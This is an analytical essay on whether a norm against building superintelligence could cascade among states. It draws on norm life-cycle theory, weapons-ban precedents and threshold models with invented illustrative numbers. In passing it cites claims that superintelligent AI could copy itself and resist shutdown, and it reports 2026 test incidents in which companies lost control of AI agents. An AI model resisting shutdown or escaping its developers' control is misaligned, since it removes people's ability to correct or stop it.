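# Norm cascades and early movers in restraint on a strategic technology

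## The norm life-cycle model and the proposed ban on superintelligence

A norm cascade is the rapid spread of a standard of behaviour among states once enough of them have adopted it. The term comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for changes in social norms within a country. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) applied it to relations between states in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They argued that international norms have a "life cycle" in which campaigners win over a few governments, adoption passes a tipping point, and other governments then follow under social pressure. Their examples were women's suffrage and the laws of war.

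Campaigners now want states to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for such a ban in October 2025. If states came to regard building superintelligence as something no responsible government does, the ban could in principle spread the way women's suffrage did. But governments may see superintelligence as decisive for economic and military power, and the norms on which the life-cycle model is based mostly required much smaller sacrifices.

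### What counts as a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, in this case states. Norms differ from other rules in having a moral element. Actors that break a norm meet disapproval, and those that keep it earn praise or, if the norm is well established, no reaction.

A norm also has to be shared. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, argued in an analysis of cybersecurity rules that announcing a norm does not create it, because a norm exists only when some relevant group holds the belief about how its members should act. A petition or a draft treaty is therefore a proposal for a norm, however many people sign it.

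Nobody can observe a shared belief directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in the justifications that governments offer. Their example is the American explanation of why the United States had to keep using landmines in South Korea. Officials would have had no reason to justify the mines unless they recognised an emerging norm against them. The test deliberately excludes conduct, because if scholars counted a norm as real only when states obeyed it, they could never ask whether norms change what states do. By this test, a norm against superintelligence could exist, and even be fairly strong, while the leading AI powers kept trying to build it and explained why they had no choice.

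### How a norm gets started

In the first stage, norm emergence, people or organisations called norm entrepreneurs campaign to establish a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was one. After a life-changing experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and through it promoted the first Geneva Convention, which required armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals. Norm entrepreneurs often gain little for themselves, and Finnemore and Sikkink think it very hard to explain their motives without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea.

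Campaigners at this stage rely on persuasion, because a private organisation can rarely force a powerful state to do anything. They begin by naming a problem and interpreting it, which sociologists call framing, and the new interpretation always has rivals. Dunant's competed with the view among military commanders that captured medics and their supplies were spoils of war. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning battles. Finnemore and Sikkink call this kind of work "strategic social construction", meaning that campaigners plan carefully to change what the other side wants.

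The states that campaigners win over become norm leaders, which adopt the norm before the tipping point and press others to follow. In most cases the norm must also become part of a treaty or an international organisation's rules before it can spread widely. These rules define what the norm forbids and what counts as a violation, and they give norm leaders procedures for coordinating censure and sanctions. Women's suffrage was an exception and spread widely without this step.

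### The tipping point

Many proposed norms never get past the first stage. Those that do reach a tipping point, after which more states adopt them quickly, even without domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when one would. They offered two conditions as tentative hypotheses.

Tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. The adopters must also include some, though not necessarily all, of the critical states, which are those whose absence would compromise the norm's aim or whose moral standing sways others. France and Britain could be critical to a landmine ban in the first sense because they produced landmines, whereas a country that had never made or used them could not.

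The clearest figures are for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink start the count at the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, an early women's rights meeting in the United States. By 1930, eighty-odd years later, twenty countries had given women the vote, about a third of those that existed at the time. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The pace rose from roughly one country every four years to more than two a year.

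The reasons for adopting women's suffrage also changed. Before 1930 no country had granted women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after that countries did so without it. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led, ten to twenty years ahead of the United States and Britain, so the norm could spread without the great powers going first.

The underlying study, *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997) by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, analysed 133 countries between 1890 and 1990. It found that national political factors mattered less and less to the adoption of women's suffrage over the century, while international links mattered more. The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele argues that in a plurality of cases reform came gradually and depended on politicians who faced electoral competition and believed that women would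 on average support their party. Both accounts may well be right, for different countries or decades. But if Teele is right about even a good share of the cases, some of the politicians who adopted this norm expected to gain power by it, which makes suffrage an easier test than it looks.

### Why other states follow

After the tipping point the norm enters its second stage, the cascade, in which it spreads through socialization rather than persuasion. Norm leaders praise governments that comply and censure those that do not, and they back this with material incentives and sanctions. Campaigners and international organisations also press governments to ratify treaties, and they monitor what governments do afterwards. After states signed the first Geneva Convention, for instance, the Red Cross helped them teach the new rules to their soldiers, and it collected and publicised information about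 violations.

Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this pressure to identity. Once enough states, and enough critical ones, have endorsed a norm, they have changed what it means to be a normal state, or a liberal or European one, and a government that hasn't endorsed it has to explain why. They identify three motives for yielding to the pressure.

Legitimation is the most political of these. A government seen as a rogue loses trust and credibility abroad. It may also lose authority at home, since citizens judge it partly by comparison with other countries and by what foreigners say about it. International approval therefore affects a government's ability to stay in power.

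States conform to show that they have adapted to their surroundings and belong to the group, much as individuals copy the people around them when they are unsure how to behave.

Finnemore and Sikkink see esteem as a deeper motive than legitimacy or conformity. Leaders sometimes follow norms because they want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. Campaigners exploit this by pointing out where individual leaders' actions don't match their words. The evidence for both conformity and esteem comes largely from experiments on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that the findings on esteem are difficult to generalise to states.

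All three motives concern a state's standing. They can persuade a government that has no strong reason to refuse, and each should get stronger as the number of non-adopters falls. But none of them restores economic or military power that a government believes it has given up. Only the material side of socialization, sanctions and incentives, could help offset that loss, and the size of those sanctions and incentives depends on who threatens or offers them.

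The last stage is internalization, in which states take the norm for granted and nobody debates it. Few people today discuss whether women should vote or whether armies may shoot medics. The actors at this stage are lawyers, professionals and civil servants, who are less visible than the actors in earlier stages. Professional training teaches people to value some things above others, and as trained professionals fill ministries and international organisations, policy comes to reflect what they learned. Habit also helps, as officials who work together repeatedly under a rule come to trust one another and stop considering the alternatives.

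### What the ban would prohibit

In terms of this sequence, the campaign against superintelligence has norm entrepreneurs and a first framing of the problem. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, launched its statement on October 22, 2025, with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first signatories. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Its preamble gives the purpose as creating common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, which is close to the standard description of what a norm entrepreneur does.

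The proposed ban would apply to the development of superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as lasting until the technology "can be deployed safely", but a ban on deployment alone would let companies build the system and keep it in the laboratory, which the signatories want to prevent.

The statement's wording is loose in other respects. In later work on norms for cyberspace, Finnemore and Hollis set out four choices that face anyone promoting a norm: whom it applies to, what behaviour it regulates, on what basis that behaviour counts as improper, and how far the group must share and absorb the expectation. The statement is clear enough about why the behaviour is improper, listing dangers from economic displacement to human extinction. It leaves almost entirely open whom the norm applies to, and does not specify whether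 the duty falls on companies or states. It also does not specify who would judge that scientists had reached a consensus, or at what point an AI system becomes too capable to build.

Even the signatories read the proposal differently. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply requires adequate safety measures. Such vagueness probably helps to gather signatures, but it would be a handicap in a treaty, where states need to know what counts as a violation.

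The two conditions also fit awkwardly with the last stage of the life cycle, internalization, when nobody questions the norm any more. This prohibition is supposed to end if the science and the public allow it, so somebody has to keep asking whether it should.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what an enforceable ban might involve. It comes from a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, the first members of its executive council. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training an AI model), and would approve and monitor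 runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is low enough that two models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times as much computation. The halt could last for decades, though people could go on using existing models. To enforce the cap, governments would track down the world's AI chips, and nobody could keep a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The coalition would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability roughly threefold each year and would soon make a cap on computation useless. Inspectors would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills for such research. States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and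 in the last resort action to disrupt their projects.

In a 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues present this draft as what the prohibition in the October statement could look like in practice. Other readings are possible, and even related drafts differ in their details. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the executive council fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. It defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that capability, and the text instead presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, a norm against superintelligence thus becomes a limit on much AI that is far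 from superintelligent.

### What adopters would give up

This raises the strategic cost of the norm, meaning the economic or military power that a state believes it gives up by following it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the United States would cede its technological lead in AI and everyone would forgo useful capabilities. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear losses. An early mover, meaning a state that restrains itself before its rivals have agreed to do the same, stands to lose even more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

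Adopting women's suffrage carried no comparable risk for a state. When New Zealand gave women the vote, no rival became stronger, and New Zealand lost nothing if other countries were slow to copy it. The laws of war are a closer comparison, and Finnemore and Sikkink chose them because security is where one would least expect norms to matter. But the first Geneva Convention spread with the argument that armies could obey it and still achieve their aims. A ban on superintelligence would require a state that believes in the technology's military value to forgo it. The more thoroughly other states abstained, the more a state outside the ban might gain from building it.

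A ban on superintelligence would also have less time to gain support than women's suffrage did. Suffrage took eighty years to reach its tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suspected that norms were spreading faster by the late twentieth century, and they cite the campaign on violence against women, which went from emergence to cascade in under twenty years. Hardin reports a belief among leading AI experts that superintelligence is less than ten years away.

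The life-cycle model was built mostly on norms that governments could adopt without becoming weaker than their rivals. We have to look to earlier weapons bans for evidence of whether approval, belonging and self-respect can still motivate a government that expects to lose a decisive advantage, and what else would be needed if they can't.

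## What makes a prohibition persuasive to its first adopters

The first governments to adopt a norm have no earlier adopters to follow, so something about the proposal, or the way campaigners present it, has to persuade them. Scholars have several hypotheses about what that is, and the proposed ban on superintelligence does well on some and badly on others.

### Harm, clarity and fit

Finnemore and Sikkink collected these hypotheses from other people's research and proposed them for testing. Some concern a norm's form. Clear and specific norms should do better than ambiguous and complex ones, and norms that claim to be good for everyone should spread further than norms tied to one local culture.

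Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's work on international campaigns offers the most specific hypothesis about how a norm's content affects its spread. They argue that norms cross borders especially well when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm or require legal equality of opportunity. Norms about bodily harm do best when the causal chain is short enough for anyone to see what did the damage. Cultures differ in what they count as harm, but Keck and Sikkink think most share a basic idea of human dignity that campaigners can appeal to.

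Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also joined the temperance movement, which became powerful but never reached a tipping point. Norms against drinking and smoking grew much stronger later, when people learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and second-hand smoke, which harm bystanders. It is plausible that a prohibition is more persuasive when the conduct harms bystanders, but a few cases can't establish a rule, especially when scholars choose them knowing how they ended.

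A new norm should also spread more easily if it fits one that people already hold, and campaigners can do a lot to create that fit. Opponents of female genital mutilation won little support while they called the practice "female circumcision", because many people think well of male circumcision. They won more once they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as a form of violence against women, which tied the issue to established human rights norms.

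### How chemical weapons became taboo

Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that a norm's content decides whether it succeeds. His main case is the taboo on chemical weapons. The taboo seems to fit the bodily-harm hypothesis because gas blinds and suffocates people, but governments treat high explosives and firebombs as ordinary weapons even though they also kill people horribly.

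States banned gas even though it was militarily useful. Price and Tannenwald argued in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996) that military establishments judged it useful on many occasions. In the Second World War, it would have been very effective against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands. The United States did not use it there, even though it faced no threat of retaliation.

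In their own explanation, luck plays a large part. Delegates at the Hague Conference of 1899 banned asphyxiating shells before anyone had developed them, and agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Germany then used chlorine in the First World War and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with howitzers, which might have ended the norm. After the war, however, the chemical industry and the supporters of gas warfare, especially in the United States and Britain, wildly exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and save the armies' chemical warfare departments. Opponents of gas spread the same fears, and the scare led to new efforts to ban it.

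At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised states to treat gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban on first use anyway. The other delegates accepted it because they thought it repeated old promises and would change little. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has supported the norm against using gas ever since.

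The laws of war already prohibited poison, and Price thinks the association with that older ban was also important in sustaining the prohibition on gas. So fit with an existing norm did matter, though it came from the history of warfare and had little to do with how much gas victims suffer.

The taboo then hardened. When the US Senate considered the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that a ban would force American soldiers to bayonet and blow up enemies whom gas could have disabled for an hour. By the 1980s governments no longer argued this way. Iraq did not admit to using gas against Iran until the last year of their war, and even then it claimed to support the general rule. Price told the American history programme BackStory (*Rules of Engagement*) that people got used to images of civilians killed from the air but never to images of civilians choking on gas. Price (2013) noted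 that both sides denied responsibility for the 2013 gas attack in Syria. He added in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that the attack provoked the United States and others to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

I think this history weakens the content hypotheses but doesn't refute them. Lobbyists could hardly have started the same panic about a new type of rifle. Price himself later found that campaigners against landmines had used graphic images of injuries very effectively. Content probably makes some norms easier to sell, while precedent and accident determine which of them governments adopt. A proposal that does badly on the tests could therefore still succeed.

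### How superintelligence does on the tests

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence can't easily point to bodily harm. Superintelligence has no victims, because it doesn't exist, and the predicted victims are everyone on Earth, who are harder to picture than a child who has stepped on a mine. The causal chain is also long. A developer has to build a system far more capable than people, the system has to pursue something its developer didn't intend, the developer has to lose control of it, and the system has to do enormous harm. People dispute every link. Existing AI does harm identifiable people, but those harms are mainly arguments for regulating existing AI. They support a ban on superintelligence only for people who already accept that existing AI leads to superintelligence.

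Campaigners face a trade-off between clarity and moral force. A cap on computation like the one Scher and colleagues propose is far more precise than the public appeal for a ban, but it has much less moral force. Many people feel that poisoning someone is wrong, but hardly anyone feels that way about a training run that uses too much computation. Precise limits also invite evasion. The Hague declaration covered shells, and Germany first used chlorine by releasing it from cylinders. An AI company could likewise look for training methods that stay under the cap.

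The ban's greatest strength is its universality. The claim that nobody should build something that could kill everybody does not depend on a particular religion or political system, and signatories of the call for a ban include scientists, politicians and faith leaders.

The prohibitions on biological weapons and human cloning partly resemble a ban on superintelligence. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of a whole class of weapons, and germs resemble uncontrolled AI in that an epidemic could spread back to the country that started it. Within a year of the 1997 announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep, the Council of Europe had opened for signature a protocol against cloning people, though nobody had yet done so. Governments broadly agreed in opposing cloned babies, but they disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research too, and in 2005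 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration instead of a worldwide treaty. A ban on superintelligence faces the same difficulty over what to include, with far more money at stake and a possible military advantage that no government expected from cloned babies.

Neither comparison is as close as the one between gas and poison, and other established norms favour building more capable AI. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the sociologists John Boli and George Thomas, who list universalism and rational progress among the central principles of world culture. AI companies can appeal to rational progress just as campaigners can appeal to universalism.

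### Banning a weapon before armies use it

States have banned things that didn't exist yet, first in the Hague declaration and more recently in the ban on blinding lasers. Some people object that such bans are impossible because governments wouldn't know what they were giving up and inspectors wouldn't know what to look for.

In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna agreed on a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The protocol prohibits states from using laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently and from transferring them to anyone. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had pressed for a ban since the 1980s. By 1995, the United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company had offered a portable one for sale, but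 no army had used such weapons widely.

The protocol on blinding lasers shows that governments can agree to give up a weapon before they have watched it injure large numbers of people. In most other respects it was an easier case than superintelligence. The laser harms a soldier's eyes directly, and everyone can imagine going blind. The protocol also required its adopters to give up very little. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and the protocol exempts blinding that is a side effect of such legitimate uses. It does not ban development or production, and it provides for no inspections. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop development, so the states that joined would give up far more.

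Philip Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords and former minister, offers another precedent in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026). He writes that Britain regulated in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s before the technology had fully materialised. This precedent is weak because the first IVF baby was born in 1978, which gave British regulators more than a decade of practice to look at.

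The Hague declaration is more instructive, partly because it was so weak. It bound its members only in wars with one another and lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined the fighting, so no member had to give up gas against an enemy who might use it. Governments agreed because they expected to lose nothing. They are unlikely to think the same about giving up superintelligence now. Hunt himself describes countries competing desperately for investment from AI companies.

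Yet the declaration mattered later, because it let diplomats in the 1920s present their ban as reaffirming an existing norm. Price and Tannenwald think the diplomats probably would not have reached agreement without it. A weak early declaration against superintelligence might be useful for the same reason. But the norm against gas recovered after failing completely in the First World War, and if the campaigners are right about superintelligence, a norm against it could not recover from even one failure.

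### If superintelligence would destroy its builder

Campaigners' best argument for the ban is that it isn't a sacrifice. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. So far the ban has looked like a sacrifice, so campaigners have had to appeal to conscience or precedent to make it acceptable.

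Browne claims that no method is in sight for controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. He expects that superintelligent AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off. Whoever built it would therefore be handing power to the system. The builder's government would lose its sovereignty along with every other government, and humanity might die out. He concludes that no state has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, so all states should in principle be able to agree on a ban.

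Browne compares this with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. The leading AI scientists now raising the alarm, he says, have no such reassuring calculation.

Hunt concedes more to the other side by granting that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence. But he argues that the leaders of such a race would endanger themselves, because they could lose control of the military systems they had embedded the AI in.

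If this argument is right, a government sacrifices much less strategically by accepting a ban, because the advantage it would give up was never available to anyone.

The argument has limits even if its premises are true. It applies only to superintelligence, but an enforceable ban would also stop a lot of weaker AI that governments could control and would like to have. A government could therefore accept Browne's whole argument and still want to stop as late as possible. The argument also shows that each state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, but not that a state should abstain while its rivals continue. A government that believes in the danger may need to see fewer other states abstain before it joins them, but abstaining alone would not protect it.

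The argument also changes the campaigners' job. Finnemore and Sikkink say that people who promote norms are ultimately trying to change views about what is good or appropriate, more than about what is true. Here, governments already want to survive, so campaigners have to convince them of a prediction. Ordinary norm campaigns offer some precedent, because suffragists had to persuade many women that the vote was in their own interest.

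Persuasion about facts is attractive because a government can keep all its existing goals and change only its plans. But new evidence could undermine a norm that depends on a prediction, in a way that it couldn't undermine the horror of poison. Such a norm may not even be a norm in the full sense, since a state that holds back purely from fear isn't following a shared moral standard and will stop holding back when the fear goes. Moral condemnation would still be useful with governments that are unsure about the danger, because it would give them a second reason to abstain.

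Knowing how destructive a weapon is also doesn't necessarily persuade people to prohibit it. Price and Tannenwald point out that the atomic bombs of 1945 did less damage than the firestorms in Tokyo a few months earlier, and that American leaders saw them as part of the same bombing campaign. The stigma against nuclear weapons came later, when thermonuclear weapons seemed disproportionate by every existing standard. If people could see Hiroshima and not conclude that a new kind of weapon needed new rules, campaigners against superintelligence can't assume that a sound technical argument will be enough.

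### How experts persuaded the superpowers

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how such an argument can reach governments. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the idea of arms control to an American epistemic community, a network of experts whose knowledge of a subject gives them influence over policy. Nobody had experienced a nuclear war between two superpowers, so leaders' expectations about such a war, and about whether they could control it, came from the experts' theories and abstract models.

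Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two of the leading strategists, argued that enemies could share an interest in limiting their weapons while remaining enemies. They treated this common interest as the essential feature of arms control. This idea made arms control part of defence policy instead of an alternative to it, so an official could support it without seeming soft.

In Adler's account the idea spread by something like evolution. The experts produced it, politicians selected it from among its rivals, and it then took hold at home and spread abroad. The experts did much of the practical work at each step, helping to persuade Congress of the value of particular agreements, working out a coherent agenda for the missile defence negotiations, and proposing ways to verify compliance. Some became full partners of the politicians and officers who made policy. The experts also passed their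 ideas to the Soviet Union. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only speed up the arms race, but Kosygin rejected the idea. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting those defences.

This is the most encouraging precedent for campaigners who want to persuade governments that superintelligence would destroy its builder. In both cases the argument has to rely on theory instead of experience, and it concludes that rivals share an interest. The precedent suggests that conversations between American and Chinese scientists and officials could matter more than the number of signatures on a petition.

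But the arms controllers had an easier case to make. Both superpowers kept enough weapons to destroy each other, and according to the theory this was stabilising. How far the experts' ideas drove events is also disputed. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for strategic stability cannot by itself explain the negotiations. On his account, the superpowers also used arms control to protect their joint dominance of the international system from challenges that they feared could make war more likely. If he is right, the experts succeeded partly because their advice suited two governments that wanted to stay dominant. A ban on superintelligence might appeal to the United States and China for a similar reason, because it would stop anyone else from overtaking them, but each would first have to give up hope of overtaking the other.

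A common objection to the ban is that AI experts disagree about the danger. Many researchers doubt that superintelligence is close, or that people would lose control of it. Even the warnings that campaigners cite vary in strength. Browne writes that if superintelligence arrived tomorrow, we would have no way to control it. But Hunt quotes statements from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that describe catastrophe as a worst case.

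Adler's study provides a partial answer. The arms control community he describes contained several factions. Some members thought conflicts of interest between countries caused wars and others blamed the weapons themselves, but they agreed that arms control was valuable in the short term and worked together against their intellectual and political rivals. AI experts could similarly support a ban while disagreeing about how likely extinction is, or whether it is the main worry. Politicians can also ignore experts altogether, as Hughes did in Washington.

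I don't think this fully answers the objection. Disagreement among the arms control experts mattered less because they were recommending modest steps, which made sense on several views of the world. A government needs much more confidence before it halts a technology that its rivals may go on developing. And when experts are divided, a government that would rather not stop can always find a qualified person to say it doesn't have to.

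### The state that trusts itself

A government might accept that superintelligence is extremely dangerous in other people's hands but believe that its own scientists could manage it. For such a government, the argument from self-interest supports stopping everyone else. It might even be a reason to hurry and build superintelligence before somebody careless does.

Browne would reply that no one has a method of controlling superintelligence, so a country's competence or good intentions make no difference. The incidents of 2026, in which companies lost control of AI agents during tests, lend this some support, though those systems fell well short of superintelligence. Campaigners can also put the burden of proof on the builder. The proposed ban does this by requiring scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe, a condition that one government's private confidence would not meet.

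These are good replies to a government that will listen, but a determined government may need little assurance, as the first nuclear test shows. The scientists who checked whether the atmosphere would burn worked in secret for one side in a war, and their calculation, which happened to be right, was enough for the test to proceed. A government that feared losing a race to superintelligence might settle for a much worse calculation, and might accept a substantial chance of disaster if it thought a rival's victory nearly as bad.

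Such confidence is likely to be greatest in the countries with the best AI researchers, which are also the countries whose restraint matters most. The argument should more easily persuade a government that doesn't expect to build superintelligence, because it faces the danger without being tempted to build the technology itself. Browne and Hunt both want Britain to lead, and they appeal to national standing as well as survival, noting that Britain held the first AI safety summit and set up the first government institute for AI safety. This fits another hypothesis that Finnemore and Sikkink collected, that states insecure about their international status embrace new norms most eagerly. Browne wants Britain to begin by prohibiting superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition. Britain would give up less than the United States or China by going first, but it would still give something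 up, since Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is based there.

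## How tipping works when restraint is costly

The governments that are easiest to persuade have little prospect of building superintelligence themselves. They can still matter in the life-cycle model, because every state that adopts a norm adds to the pressure on the rest. Whether that pressure can sway the governments that might build superintelligence depends on how much they think they would lose by abstaining, and on whether that loss grows or shrinks as other states abstain. Finnemore and Sikkink had no theory of why norms tip, but sociologists had developed a theory of tipping in crowds twenty years earlier, and it can account for such losses.

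### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two alternatives where each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others choose the same way. His main example is a riot, which gets safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter. Each person joins once the share of the group already rioting reaches their threshold, the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. People with a threshold of zero, whom he calls instigators, will riot alone, and people who would never join have a threshold of 100 per cent.

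In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Two rioters bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, nobody joins the instigator, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

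If a share r of the group has acted, everyone with a threshold of r or less acts in the next round. F(r) is the share of people with such thresholds. Participation grows as long as F(r) is larger than r, and it stops at an equilibrium where F(r) = r.

The average threshold is a poor guide to where this process ends. Granovetter also gave 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If most thresholds are close to the average, no more than about six people riot. Once the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes roughly 12.2, nearly everyone riots, because enough people then have low thresholds to bring in the others. Likewise, two groups of governments could be equally willing on average to ban superintelligence, yet differ greatly in how many end up banning it.

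People may also hold back because they can't see how many others have already acted. Granovetter describes women who would use birth control if enough of their neighbours did, but whose neighbours already use it in secret. This somewhat supports the campaigners' strategy of collecting public signatures. The statement on superintelligence was meant to create common knowledge of opposition, which in Granovetter's model could start a cascade even if the statement changed nobody's mind.

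An actor can reach its threshold for joining, however, without sharing the norm. The sociologist David Matza interviewed delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law or particularly want to. They joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. A government might sign a ban for similar reasons. It would count as an adopter in the model, but it might well leave if the pressure eased.

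### Adding the cost of restraint

A threshold combines all of an actor's costs and benefits in one number. To see what strategic cost does, we can separate them with a simple formula. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers below are invented. Suppose that a state adopts a norm when

s × x + b ≥ c

where x is the share of states that have adopted it, s is the strength of social pressure, b is the state's own gain from restraint, and c is its strategic cost. The state's adoption threshold is then (c − b) / s, so it rises with the cost and falls as pressure gets stronger.

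In this example, there are 200 states and s is 1. For 190 of them, or 95 per cent, c − b is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, because they have no realistic chance of building superintelligence and so give up little by forgoing it. For the other ten, c − b is 3, because they expect the technology to determine which countries are powerful.

One state has a threshold of zero and adopts alone. A second follows, and the total then climbs to 4, 8, 16, 31, 59, 112 and 190, where it stops. The other ten would join only if x reached 3, and x can't be larger than 1. Social pressure would have to be more than three times as strong before they joined.

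In this case, the norm would have spread to 95 per cent of states in a classic cascade without changing the plans of any state likely to build superintelligence. It would look very successful, but even one remaining builder might defeat the purpose of the ban. Models that give everyone the same preferences miss this possibility. Berger et al. argue in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* that assuming uniform preferences has made people too optimistic about tipping in environmental behaviour, and that differences in preferences can limit how far tipping goes.

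Higher costs also raise the tipping point. In the case above, the cascade began with the first state, so there was effectively no tipping point. If c − b for the 190 ordinary states instead ranges from 0.2 to 0.58, no state adopts unprompted, and campaigners have to persuade the first adopters. If they start with the states where c − b is lowest, they need a third of all states before the rest follow on their own. With fewer, the pressure would be too weak to keep some of the recruits in. Adding 0.1 to every state's cost raises the tipping point from a third to a half, and adding another 0.1 raises it to two thirds.

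Which states campaigners recruit also matters. *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, an article about reversing harmful traditions, advises against targeting people who are already open to change. The formula shows why this might work. If campaigners first won firm commitments from the most reluctant of the 190 ordinary states, they would need only a little over a fifth of all states, because the more willing ones would then join without being asked. But reluctant governments are harder to persuade, so this approach wouldn't necessarily save effort.

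The exact figures deserve little weight. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) criticise models of this kind because the modeller has to choose the payoffs, usually with little evidence, and small changes in their order can change the result dramatically. They propose that people mostly act by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this, without weighing payoffs. Finnemore and Sikkink similarly say that a cascade changes what it means to be a normal state. If governments come to see building superintelligence as unthinkable, c falls, and the formula is too pessimistic because it treats costs as fixed. This gives some hope for the ten high-cost states, though it assumes that the norm can change how they see themselves before they finish building.

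### When each abstention raises the prize

So far a state's cost has stayed the same however many others abstain. This is doubtful for a technology that might make one country dominant, because whoever continues after most rivals have stopped faces less competition and has more to gain. Suppose then that the cost rises by k for each unit of x. A state now adopts when

(s − k) × x + b ≥ c

so the growing prize cancels some or all of the social pressure.

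If the growing prize affects all 190 states for which c − b ranges from 0 to 0.5, the cascade still reaches all of them when k is 0.25, but it takes fourteen rounds instead of nine. When k is 0.5, the cascade never starts. The first state adopts, but it makes up only 0.5 per cent of the 200 states, and the next state's threshold has risen to slightly more than that. A growing prize can therefore prevent a cascade even when it is only half as strong as social pressure.

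If k is larger than s, each new adopter makes a rival less willing to join. For example, if s is 1 and k is 1.5, a state with c − b of 3 falls short of adopting by 3 when nobody has adopted and by almost 3.5 when 95 per cent have. A state whose own gain exceeds its cost by 0.2 would abstain alone, but it will want to resume building once more than 40 per cent of states have stopped.

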